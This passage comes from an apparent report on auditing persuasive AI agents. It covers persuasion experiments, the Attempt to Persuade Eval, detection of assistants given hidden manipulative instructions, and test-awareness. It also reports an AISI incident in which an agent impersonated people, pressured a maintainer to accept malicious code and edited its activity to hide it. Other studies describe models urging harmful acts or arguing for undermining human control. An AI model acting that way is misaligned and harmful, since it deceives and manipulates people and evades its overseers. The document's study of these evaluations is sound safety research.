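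The researchers told several leading models to persuade by providing information, and in the first two experiments these models moved people 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did. Ordinary people recruited online managed 4.7 points, the winners of a three-week persuasion tournament 7.2, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, including four world champions, managed 8.3, even though they had helped choose the issues and had been paid to research them. After eight hours of practice with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they managed 9.7, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

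The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Settings such as reply length are therefore part of what an auditor is testing. An adviser that the bank limits to short replies might be much less persuasive than the same model without the limit.

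The last experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Donations are stronger evidence about behaviour than slider responses, though £1 is a small sum and Save the Children is an easy cause to like.

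### How long the effect lasts

Most studies measure belief within minutes of the conversation, when the effect is probably near its peak. The experiments on political persuasion published in December 2025 measured it again a month later. In the British one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. David Rand, a senior author of that study and a companion study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, gave AFP rounder figures of about half for Britain and a third for the United States, in a report that Vanguard printed. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* also gives one-third for the election study, and presents it as an answer to critics who thought the shifts were too volatile to matter.

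The AI Security Institute study has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

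An older result fits a slow decline less well. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the effect of AI conversations on hypothetical party preferences was only 0.8% after one week. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* also used GPT-4o, so the model is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference might come from what was measured, because people may return to a party more readily than to a view on a single policy.

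A fading belief shift is reassuring only if the person didn't act on it in the meantime. A customer who moves her savings ten minutes after talking to the adviser acts when the belief is strongest, and her savings stay where she moved them after the belief fades. For an agent that sells something, the immediate effect may matter more than what is left after a month. For an agent that campaigns, the effect on election day and the number of times people talk to it before then matter most. None of these studies shows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

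### Consent with the purpose concealed

Researchers who measure persuasion usually have to hide something from participants, and what they hid varied across these studies. In the election study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Researchers in the British study of expert persuaders did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. DeepMind concealed the most. It told participants in the finance and health studies that they were testing a new platform, and told those in the policy studies that local non-profits were research partners. The non-profits didn't exist, and DeepMind barred the policy participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't find out.

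How much of this concealment is necessary depends on how much disclosing each fact would change the result. Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to change it little, since research cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Telling people that the AI is biased probably changes it more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models persuade less well when people think they are partisan. An auditor of the savings adviser could therefore tell participants at the start that they will talk to an AI and that some of what it tells them may be wrong or one-sided. The auditor could not reveal the bank's instruction to push its own fund, because the instruction's effect depends on the customer not knowing about it.

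People who agree to a study on these terms accept that the researchers will withhold something, without knowing what. Their consent is real but incomplete until the debriefing. If participants can then withdraw their data, they can at least refuse to contribute to a study they would not have joined if they had known what was being withheld.

### Harmless stakes

Researchers can also design the task so that people who are persuaded lose little or nothing. DeepMind used small bonuses and invented products, and the donation experiment used a charity that few people would regret supporting. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had the model argue only for the consensus view among economists and told it not to fabricate evidence, so a persuaded participant would probably end up better informed.

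For its study of voice persuasion, OpenAI recruited over 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, so a few changed votes were very unlikely to affect the outcome. The 2025 election study was less cautious. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in late summer 2024, over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris while both were running for president. Voters whose chatbot argued for the other side's candidate moved towards that candidate by roughly two to four points out of 100. Rand told AFP that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, said afterwards that they would vote differently.

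Some of the American bots supported Trump and others Harris, so their effects on the national result would have partly cancelled out, but each voter was still being influenced on a real choice. Removing that risk usually makes the task less like the one the auditor cares about. With a past election or an invented candidate, the researchers would not have learned how well the bots do against loyalties that people hold.

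### Debriefing and correction

DeepMind's participants finished with a video, a written explanation and a mandatory quiz. A quiz can show whether someone understood that the fund was invented and the chatbot had a hidden goal. To learn whether the person's beliefs have returned to what they were before, researchers have to ask about those beliefs again after the debriefing.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did ask again in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, the revised version of the conspiracy study described in the previous section. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it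 argued against it.

In the correction, participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a fresh copy of a model that had been given the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions, and it rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour began at 49 out of 100, rose to 99 after the first conversation and ended at 10.

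So a thorough correction can undo an induced belief, at least for a few minutes. The result is weaker evidence about how long the correction lasts, because the last rating came straight after it. The correction had also just made it obvious which answer the researchers wanted, and some participants may have given that answer for this reason. The drop below the starting point is a side effect, since the researchers used a second AI conversation to repair the damage from the first and moved people to a new position. That seems acceptable for claims about chemicals from aircraft, but it would be harder to defend for a disputed policy question, where the researchers have no correct answer to offer and the debriefing should return people to their own view.

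The correction may also leave some effects of the first conversation in place. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found that when the model argued for one theory, participants also came to believe more in theories it hadn't mentioned and to trust AI more. After the correction, the researchers measured belief only in the theory discussed, so we don't know whether these other effects were reversed. In another experiment, they told the model to use only accurate claims, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by selecting and arranging true facts in misleading ways. A debriefing that works by refuting false statements would have few to refute in such a conversation.

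Participants are unlikely to make up for a weak debriefing by spotting the errors themselves. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). In each experiment, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out before giving a final rating. In an audit, such people would miss a debriefing on the last page, so the auditor should send it to them separately.

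If an auditor corrects participants immediately, it can't measure how much of the induced belief would have remained after a month. OpenAI waited until participants had completed a follow-up survey a week later before playing them clips that supported the opposing view. This let it measure persistence, but left participants uncorrected for that week, which may be too long for a false claim about medicine. An auditor could instead correct most participants immediately and delay correction only for a small group whose induced beliefs could do no harm in the meantime.

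### Leaving out vulnerable people

Auditors can exclude people whom the agent might hurt badly, but identifying them is harder. Costello and colleagues pooled their experiments to see whose beliefs the AI could change most. Depending on which side the AI had argued, beliefs ended up 17.5 points apart in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points apart in the most persuadable quarter. Age, political leaning, religiosity and race did not reliably predict who was in which group. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

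Excluding the elderly, for example, would therefore not have removed the most persuadable people from these experiments. Asking people how much they trust AI would be a better way to screen them. Vulnerability also depends on how much a person could lose, not only on how easily they are persuaded. When testing the savings adviser, an auditor might exclude people who are in debt or have a gambling problem, because even a harmless exercise could give them ideas they act on later.

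Every exclusion also narrows the conclusion. Costello and colleagues admitted only people whose initial belief was strictly between 25 and 75, to compare persuasion in both directions fairly. This excluded firm believers, so the experiments don't show how an agent would affect them, including whether it would entrench their beliefs further. If the auditor leaves out people in debt, the report should not say that the adviser is safe for all the bank's customers.

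### Stopping once the answer is clear

A stopping rule ends recruitment as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so that no more people than necessary are exposed to the agent. Researchers have to fix the rule in advance. If they test at the usual 5% threshold halfway through and again at the end, and stop at the first positive result, an agent with no effect will appear to have one about 8% of the time. They can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the halfway point.

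Suppose the auditor of the savings adviser plans to recruit 800 people for each version, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, as before. After 400 people per group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.56 points. Under a common rule for analyzing the data twice, the study can stop at this point if the observed effect is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, or about 4.4 points. If the instruction's true effect is 5 points, this happens about two times in three, and 400 fewer people are exposed to the instructed adviser. Stopping early makes the estimate less precise. The estimate also tends to be too high, because a study is more likely to stop early when chance has inflated the observed effect.

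The AI Security Institute study, by contrast, recruited as many people as its budget, schedule and participant pool allowed. With the same standard deviation, about 40 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 14 points. But the researchers also wanted to know whether the AI beat world-class debaters and whether its advantage held across issues and kinds of people, and those questions take thousands of conversations. An auditor who only needs to know whether the adviser steers people at all has much less reason to keep recruiting. It would also be sensible to set a second rule that stops the study for safety, for example if more than a few participants move by over 40 points or report distress.

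### From small harms to large ones

These protections keep the harm in a study small, which limits what the study can show about an agent that might persuade people to hand over their life savings or refuse cancer treatment. King writes that DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

An agent that can persuade people to stake a pound on the wrong fund may not be able to persuade them to stake their savings on it. People with a lot to lose may ask a relative, sleep on it or look up the fees. DeepMind's participants could not have looked up anything useful, because the funds didn't exist. They also had little reason to resist, since the loss was trivial and they were being paid for their attention.

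Auditors cannot safely assume that people will be more guarded when more is at stake. A frightened patient or a lonely pensioner may be easier to influence than a survey participant, and an agent in use has weeks to influence them instead of fifteen minutes. A laboratory result could therefore overestimate or underestimate serious harm, and a larger sample would not show which. Similarly, a finding of no effect can rule out a large effect on a £1 choice without ruling out one on a mortgage. Auditors would also need records of ordinary use to tell whether laboratory effects appear in ordinary life, even at similar stakes.

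An auditor can learn a little more by varying the stakes within the safe range. Suppose the instructed adviser raises the share of people who choose the worse fund by 12 percentage points when 1 euro is at stake, 9 points when it is 10 euros and 6 points when it is 100, and the auditor quietly refunds all losses afterwards. The effect shrinks by 3 points with each tenfold increase. If that continued, it would be about 1 point for the customer with 5,000 euros. But it could just as well level off at 5 points, and the auditor cannot tell which from three measurements. The auditor would still learn that the effect weakens as the stakes rise, which can't be learned from a single study with a £1 bonus.

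The comparison between two versions of an agent probably generalises to higher stakes better than the measured size of the effect does. If the instructed adviser moves people towards the worse fund and the neutral one doesn't, the instruction could plausibly cause harm at higher stakes too, though the amount is unknown.

Another way round the ceiling is to test large effects in a direction that helps people. Researchers may try to persuade smokers to quit, or believers in a dangerous theory to give it up, and the results might indicate what the same agent could do for a worse cause. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the model raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts on average, which gives this approach some support. But large changes were more common when the model argued against a theory, with 16% of participants moving by 40 points or more,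 compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

The effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy theory differed even more when the researchers measured behaviour. The ethical limit applied here too, since they would not induce people to publish conspiracy theories. Participants in the fourth experiment instead wrote mock posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by fewer than 9 points with each of the three models that usually complied, even though these models had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points. An auditor who had measured only the helpful direction would have greatly overestimated how far the agent could get people to spread a falsehood. For a different kind of behaviour, the auditor might underestimate the harmful effect, but the experiment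 needed to find out would be unethical.

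## Testing what an agent attempts when no person is in the conversation

No ethics board would let researchers measure how well an agent recruits people to a terrorist group, but an auditor can still measure the agent's propensity to try without exposing anyone. The evidence of an attempt is the text the agent writes, and the agent writes it whether or not a person is reading. A second language model can write the replies needed to keep the conversation going past the first message.

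A simulated person has to do less in this kind of test than in a test of efficacy. It must give the agent the same openings a human would, but its beliefs needn't change as a human's would, because nobody is measuring them. An AI savings adviser, for example, might appeal to guilt only when a customer hesitates, or press harder once she mentions a debt. If the simulated customers never hesitate or mention a debt, the auditor will find fewer attempts than the agent would make with real customers.

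### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). In APE, an attempt is any content that apparently aims to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The test consists of 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories are harmless: facts, and opinions such as that cake is better than pie. The other four are controversial political and social claims, conspiracy theories, proposals to undermine human control of AI (for example, by giving the model unrestricted access to a computer), and "non-controversially harmful" statements, which incite acts such as murder, trafficking and torture.

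For each statement, the program picks a starting belief between 0 and 20 out of 100, so that the simulated person always begins by disagreeing, and GPT-4o writes an opening message from a person who holds that belief. The model under test has instructions to persuade this person of the statement "as if your life depends on it". The two models exchange messages for only three rounds, because in longer conversations the models tended to drift off topic or start flattering the other side. After each of the persuader's messages, GPT-4o, now acting as judge, reads the whole conversation and decides whether the latest message was an attempt to persuade. A smaller model checks for refusals. The software can also track the simulated person's belief, but the researchers left this out of their results because they did not want to base conclusions on a language model's report of its own opinion.

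People still have a part in this method, because somebody has to check the judge. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict on 84% of them. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

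The researchers report a kappa of 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of messages. The judge's agreement rate was therefore about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The judge probably does better than this on ordinary messages, since the sample deliberately included rare, difficult cases and left out obvious refusals. But its agreement with the human labels was lowest, at 77%, on the most harmful statements, where the three humans agreed with one another most. The sample also contained no conspiracy theories and no statements about undermining control, so the judge's accuracy on those is unknown.

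The judge was poor at grading how hard a model was trying. When Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade at one of two levels of intensity, the judge identified the level 86% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 58% with three levels and to 2% with a hundred. An auditor can use such a judge to count attempts, but should not rely on it to detect whether one agent pushes slightly harder than another.

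### Which models made the attempt

In the first round, every model argued for the harmless statements every time, and most also argued for conspiracy theories and for undermining human control. The models differed much more on the worst statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and a small Llama model refused to argue for almost all of them, while GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100.

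When Kowal and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o directly for help with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. Its developer had evidently trained it not to help a user commit a crime, but this training did not reliably stop it from urging the user to commit one. An auditor who tests only whether a model will help with dangerous acts would miss this behavior.

A modified model can also behave much worse than the original. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service in a way that removed its safeguards. Its refusal rates had ranged from 10% to 40% across the kinds of harmful statement, and they fell to between 0% and 3%. An audit therefore has to test the version that people will use.

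In February 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a retest with newer models, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful statements. They also refused to argue for conspiracy theories and undermining control 15% to 20% of the time, whereas their predecessors had hardly ever refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

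| Model | Tested | Attempts on the most harmful statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2025 | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 30–35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | 2026 | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 2026 | about 25% |

The reasoning setting controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. It made a large difference to Gemini 3 Pro and none to the other two, so the finding that Gemini complied with almost anything seems to apply to its low setting. The wording of the instructions mattered less. Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion on 75% of the worst statements when the researchers removed the sentences about a research study and about its life depending on the result.

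Gemini's scores have also swung between releases. After the researchers told Google about their first results, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 50 percentage points on some kinds of harmful statement, but Gemini 3 Pro reversed the improvement. All three companies have since released newer models, so an auditor shouldn't assume that February's scores apply to the new ones, and should repeat the test with each release.

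Kowal and colleagues also compared their results with Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google had likewise found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones, but reported no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues think it most likely is more effective, because Google's estimates of the odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled. But some of the error bars covered nearly the whole chart, so the data are compatible with no change. The test of attempts cannot show whether the model is more effective, because it involved no people whose beliefs could change.

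Even a score of zero leaves some room for doubt. Suppose an auditor holds $n$ independent test conversations with the savings adviser and never sees a false deadline. The highest true rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so that} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if the adviser invents no deadlines in 300 test conversations, it could still invent them in 1% of its conversations with customers. If it talks to 50,000 customers a month, that is 500 people. More test conversations are cheap and expose no one, so an auditor has little reason to stop at 300. The 1% figure also assumes that the test conversations resemble those with customers, and running more tests does not make that assumption safer.

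### When nobody tells the agent to persuade

APE instructs the model to persuade, so it measures whether the model obeys. A deployed agent may push its views on people even if the company never gave it that instruction. To test for this, *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) removed the instruction to persuade from APE and ran the evaluation on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless subjects, after removing every argument that relied on deception. The fine-tuned model argued for 59% of the conspiracy theories, up from 23%, and for 33% of the statements about undermining control, up from 25%. Its attempts on the 100 worst statements rose from zero to four, a difference too small to rule out chance. The increase on conspiracy theories is much too large to be chance, although it comes from one training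 run of one small model.

Fine-tuning the same model on stereotypically evil answers had a larger effect. The model then argued for 82% of the worst statements, up from none. Its score on harmless facts dropped from 91% to 6%, but it may still have been trying to persuade. The test looks only for arguments in favour of each statement, so it counts a model that argues against a true one as making no attempt.

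The scores before fine-tuning suggest that the judge may overcount persuasion attempts. The original model scored 78% on controversial statements with no instruction to persuade, yet it sets out both sides in the examples that Chang and colleagues print. In the original APE, the judge's instructions also stated that the assistant's task was to persuade the user, which may make the judge more likely to mark a neutral answer as an attempt. An auditor can check for this by giving the judge replies that people agree are balanced and counting how many it marks as attempts.

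If the bank fine-tunes the savings adviser on honest sales conversations, it should test the result on subjects unrelated to savings, because the training may make the adviser argue for things on those subjects too.

### Detecting an assistant with a hidden aim

The savings adviser's problem is more subtle than incitement to murder, because the adviser is supposed to give advice and the auditor has to tell good advice from advice that favours the bank's fund. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) studied this in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, using simulated users who faced eight decisions, from what to have for lunch to whether to put savings into stocks or a high-interest account. About four in five of the assistants had instructions to support the user's goals, and the rest had instructions to lead the user to a decision that contradicted those goals. The study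 came out of a hackathon and used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so it is only a first indication of what newer models might do.

The malicious assistants used flattery, anxiety and reassurance without being instructed to. In one conversation, a simulated user wanted to report unethical behaviour at work. The assistant praised his father's integrity, warned him that he could become known as a troublemaker and end up in a dead-end job, and presented a quieter course as a way to protect his career.

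A language model then tried to identify the malicious assistants from the transcripts. It summarised what each side seemed to intend, then answered yes or no to whether there was manipulation, and missed 73% of the malicious assistants. When the researchers instead asked for a score from 0 to 10 and set the threshold at 2, it missed only 20%. A scale can evidently help even if small differences in score mean little, because the auditor can act on weak suspicions that would be lost in a yes-or-no answer.

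The lower threshold also produced more false positives. The abstract reports none, but the detailed results show 15 among roughly 6,500 conversations with benign assistants under the yes-or-no method, and 129, or 2%, under the scored one. How much a 2% rate matters depends on how rare manipulation is. If 1% of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, a detector with these error rates would correctly flag 80 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 200 of the other 9,900. Most of the flagged conversations would be innocent, so a person would have to read them before anyone accused the bank. The detector might also do somewhat worse on new data, because the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold that worked best on these conversations.

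Both miss rates can include conversations that contained nothing to detect, because Pi and colleagues labelled each conversation by the assistant's instructions rather than by what it said. If a malicious assistant gave sound advice about lunch, failing to flag it still counted as a miss.

More worryingly, when the researchers let the malicious assistants plan a strategy before talking, the detector gave them lower manipulation scores, but the simulated users accepted their advice more often. In the longer conversations, the acceptance rate rose from about 6% to 36%. Real people might respond differently, but the detector scored the assistants' text, so the lower scores do not depend on how people respond. They suggest that an auditor who counts obvious cues could rate a clumsy agent as more manipulative than a skilful one. An auditor of the savings adviser should therefore also check the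 content of its advice. A detector of manipulative language would not pick up omitted fees, but anyone with a list of the fees could easily spot the omission.

### Auditing a deployed agent with paired accounts

An outside auditor usually cannot see the agent's instructions or logs, so the remaining option is to open accounts and talk to it. If the accounts differ in only one attribute, such as age, any systematic difference in the agent's behavior must come from that attribute.

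In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit the feed on the social network X during and after the US election of November 2024. They created 14 fictional personas based on census and political survey data, and gave each persona 80 accounts. They randomly split these accounts into four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's own details, and each of the others changed one visible signal: the location, the age or the gender suggested by the display name. GPT-4o read the posts on each account's feed and decided whether to like them, follow the author, read the replies or do nothing.

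The design solves a problem that besets comparisons between real users. A 25-year-old and a 55-year-old see different posts partly because they click on different things. In this audit, all 80 accounts of a persona had the same instructions for behaving, whatever age they displayed. If $Y$ is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and $\pi$ is the fixed way of behaving, the effect of changing the visible signal from $s_0$ to $s_1$ is

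$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_1, \pi] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_0, \pi]$$

For this comparison to work, GPT-4o has to behave the same way on both sides and realistically enough for the platform to personalise the feed, but it doesn't have to behave exactly like a person.

The 1,120 accounts recorded over 200,000 views of posts. Averaged over all personas, changing the visible age, gender or location had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. But the effects differed between personas. For all six outcomes, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that these signals had no effect on any persona. Of the 252 separate estimates, 26 passed the usual 5% threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance. Changing the gender could increase left-leaning posts for one persona and reduce them for another. Morosini and colleagues present the persona-level results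 as exploratory because each estimate rests on small groups of accounts.

The study also used the accounts to compare X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. Toxic posts made up only about 4% of the chronological feed and were 39% more common in the algorithmic one. They were 80% more common for left-leaning personas, with no clear difference for right-leaning ones. All the accounts were new and the period was politically unusual, so the figures may not hold for established users or at other times.

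On X's feed, the accounts mostly reacted to posts that other people had already written, but a conversational agent responds partly to what the account writes. A small difference in wording between two accounts could therefore cause a difference that looks like discrimination. The auditor can prevent this by sending identical opening messages and comparing the first replies. After that the conversations diverge, because each simulated customer answers what the adviser has just said. Fixed scripts would keep the customers' messages identical, but the messages would soon stop making sense as replies. It seems best to report the first reply and the whole conversation separately, since the first reply isolates the agent's response to the attribute and the whole conversation includes everything that follows from it.

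An agent can also answer the same message differently each time, so one pair of accounts proves little. Suppose the auditor holds 200 conversations as a customer aged 35 and 200 as a customer aged 75, and the adviser invents a deadline in 3 conversations with the younger customer and 15 with the older one. The rates are 1.5% and 7.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the adviser treats the older customer worse. With 20 conversations on each side, the same rates would produce only one or two invented deadlines in total, too few to show a difference.

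The audit of X could also use the chronological feed as a baseline, but a bank's website offers no neutral version of its adviser. If the adviser steers every customer towards the fund equally hard, paired accounts will show no difference, which the auditor could mistake for a clean result. To detect this steering, the auditor has to compare the advice with an independent standard or, if they can get access, with advice from the same underlying model without the bank's instructions.

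Paired accounts can affect outsiders too. The accounts on X never posted, to limit their effect on other users, and Morosini and colleagues say that accounts that did post would need much closer ethical review. A private chat with a savings adviser carries less of this risk, but the auditor should still stop before the adviser passes the conversation to a human employee, who has not agreed to take part.

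### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods depend on an agent behaving in a test as it does with customers. An agent that recognises a test might behave better than usual. It might also behave worse, if it concludes that the people in the conversation are fictional and can't be harmed. The auditor usually can't tell in advance whether a test will make the agent look better or worse than it is with customers.

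APE is openly a test, since the persuader's instructions present the task as a research study. Its simulated people are also rather uniform, and many in the published examples open with "I strongly believe". Removing the mention of a study and the remark about the model's life made Gemini 3 Pro attempt persuasion somewhat less often, so this framing may have encouraged compliance. The removed sentences also made the request more forceful, so the drop does not show that the model recognised a test.

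The evidence from more realistic tests is also unclear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recently investigated agents that had acted against real people during an evaluation, and could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. AISI's *Incident Report* says the analysis so far gives a mixed picture. According to the institute's technical report, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, it is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. An outside auditor who sees only replies is unlikely to do better than an institute that had the full transcripts.

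An auditor can at least measure how much the obvious signs of a test matter by using the paired design again, with two sets of conversations that differ only in whether they announce a test. If the savings adviser invents deadlines in 1% of the announced tests and 6% of the others, announced tests understate the problem. The comparison can't reveal signs that both sets share, such as customers who write too neatly. To find those, the auditor would have to compare the tests with records of the agent's ordinary use.

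### Tests that reach people outside them

A test with no human participants can still expose people if the agent has access to the internet. AISI disclosed such a case in August 2026. Its staff had tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, they had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

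In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into publicly used open-source software. It looked up the software's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm.

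The agent turned to deception to complete its task, although AISI was not testing persuasion and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer was still exposed to it without consenting. The Zurich researchers at least knew which Reddit members their bots were addressing, but AISI's staff learned that the agent was addressing anyone only when a general security alarm went off.

The institute stresses that these were a few events under unusual conditions and that it cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route, which may have pushed it to try others. But agents also acted this way in some runs where the instructions were correct.

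Before testing a persuasive agent, an auditor should set limits on what the agent can reach. If the agent only exchanges text with a simulated customer, it cannot reach anyone else. If it can also send email, post messages or browse the web, the auditor should give it closed copies of those services, populated by simulated people. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. For a persuasive agent, the monitoring should cover any message to an address outside the test, and a person should have to approve the message before it is sent.

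The instructions should state whom the agent may contact, but the auditor shouldn't rely on the agent to obey them. The auditor should also confirm that the agent can complete its task by permitted means, and keep the names of real people out of the scenario. If a message reaches someone anyway, the auditor owes that person the same debriefing a study participant would get. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software, to notify the users the agent had contacted and to remove what it had left behind. An auditor can do this only with a complete record of the agent's outgoing messages, so logging has to be set up before the test begins.

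## Simulated people as targets of persuasion

To estimate how far an agent would change people's minds, and not just record what it attempts, an auditor can measure how far it changes a simulated person's mind. This measurement is useful only if a real person would have responded in much the same way. The method is attractive because a simulated target can hear the case for a terrorist group or a worthless investment without coming to harm, needs no debriefing, and can go through the same conversation a thousand times.

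Auditors don't always need a simulated target that resembles people in every respect. If the auditor wants to know which of two versions of the bank's savings adviser steers customers harder, a simulated customer that exaggerates every belief shift threefold would still give the right answer. One whose shifts are realistic on average might give the wrong answer if it responds to things that don't affect real people. The auditor also needs the size of the shifts to be right when estimating how far customers would move, and the timing to be right when finding out which message moved them.

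### Three kinds of target

Most simulated targets are language models that play a character. The auditor might tell a model that it is a retired nurse with 5,000 euros and little trust in banks, let the adviser talk to it, and ask the model after each message how much it agrees that the fund is a good place for its savings. This is cheap, works for any subject and produces fluent replies. But the model makes up each rating when asked, and nothing in the program determines what the nurse believes or what would change her mind.

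A rule-based rational target has fixed preferences and chooses whatever serves them best, given the facts it has heard. For example, a simulated customer who cares only about fees and past returns would switch to the bank's fund if the adviser's facts favoured it, and would ignore any remark about her children. The auditor knows exactly why such a target changed its choice, but people do not choose this way.

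The third kind stores the target's beliefs as numbers outside the language model and updates them with a formula. The language model only interprets the agent's messages and writes the replies. In principle, this lets the target converse naturally while the auditor can inspect how its beliefs change. Unlike methods that predict people's belief shifts from a finished transcript, all three kinds of target also have to answer the agent, so an early mistake can change the rest of the conversation.

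### Language models that play people

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) ran the same experiment on people and simulated people. The 1,129 human participants, all American, either read a statement about climate change and plastic or had a short chat with a bot that encouraged them to live more sustainably. Two groups of simulated participants then went through the same questionnaires and conversations. One group had the characteristics of the 1,129 real participants, and the other consisted of 1,200 invented profiles.

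| Average shift, as a percentage of the scale | People | Simulated from real people | Invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act sustainably | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

People barely shifted, while both simulated groups shifted several times as far. Using real people's characteristics reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it. An auditor couldn't correct for it by dividing every result by the same number, because the invented profiles overstated the human shift by a factor of about 7 for policy, 15 for consumption and 27 for intentions.

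The questionnaire asked how much single-use plastic participants had already been using, which a few minutes of conversation cannot change. Human participants gave almost the same answer before and after, but the simulated participants' answers moved by about a fifth of the scale. Doudkin and colleagues attribute this shift to a tendency to give socially desirable answers. An auditor can easily catch an over-responsive target by including a question like this, since any sizeable shift in the answers must be an error.

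The researchers had also used simulated people to decide what to test. They tried seven persuasion strategies on 15,000 synthetic agents and chose four of the most effective for the main experiment. Those four had almost no detectable effect on people, and nothing in the simulation had indicated that they would fail. The researchers never tested the other three on people, so those might have done no better.

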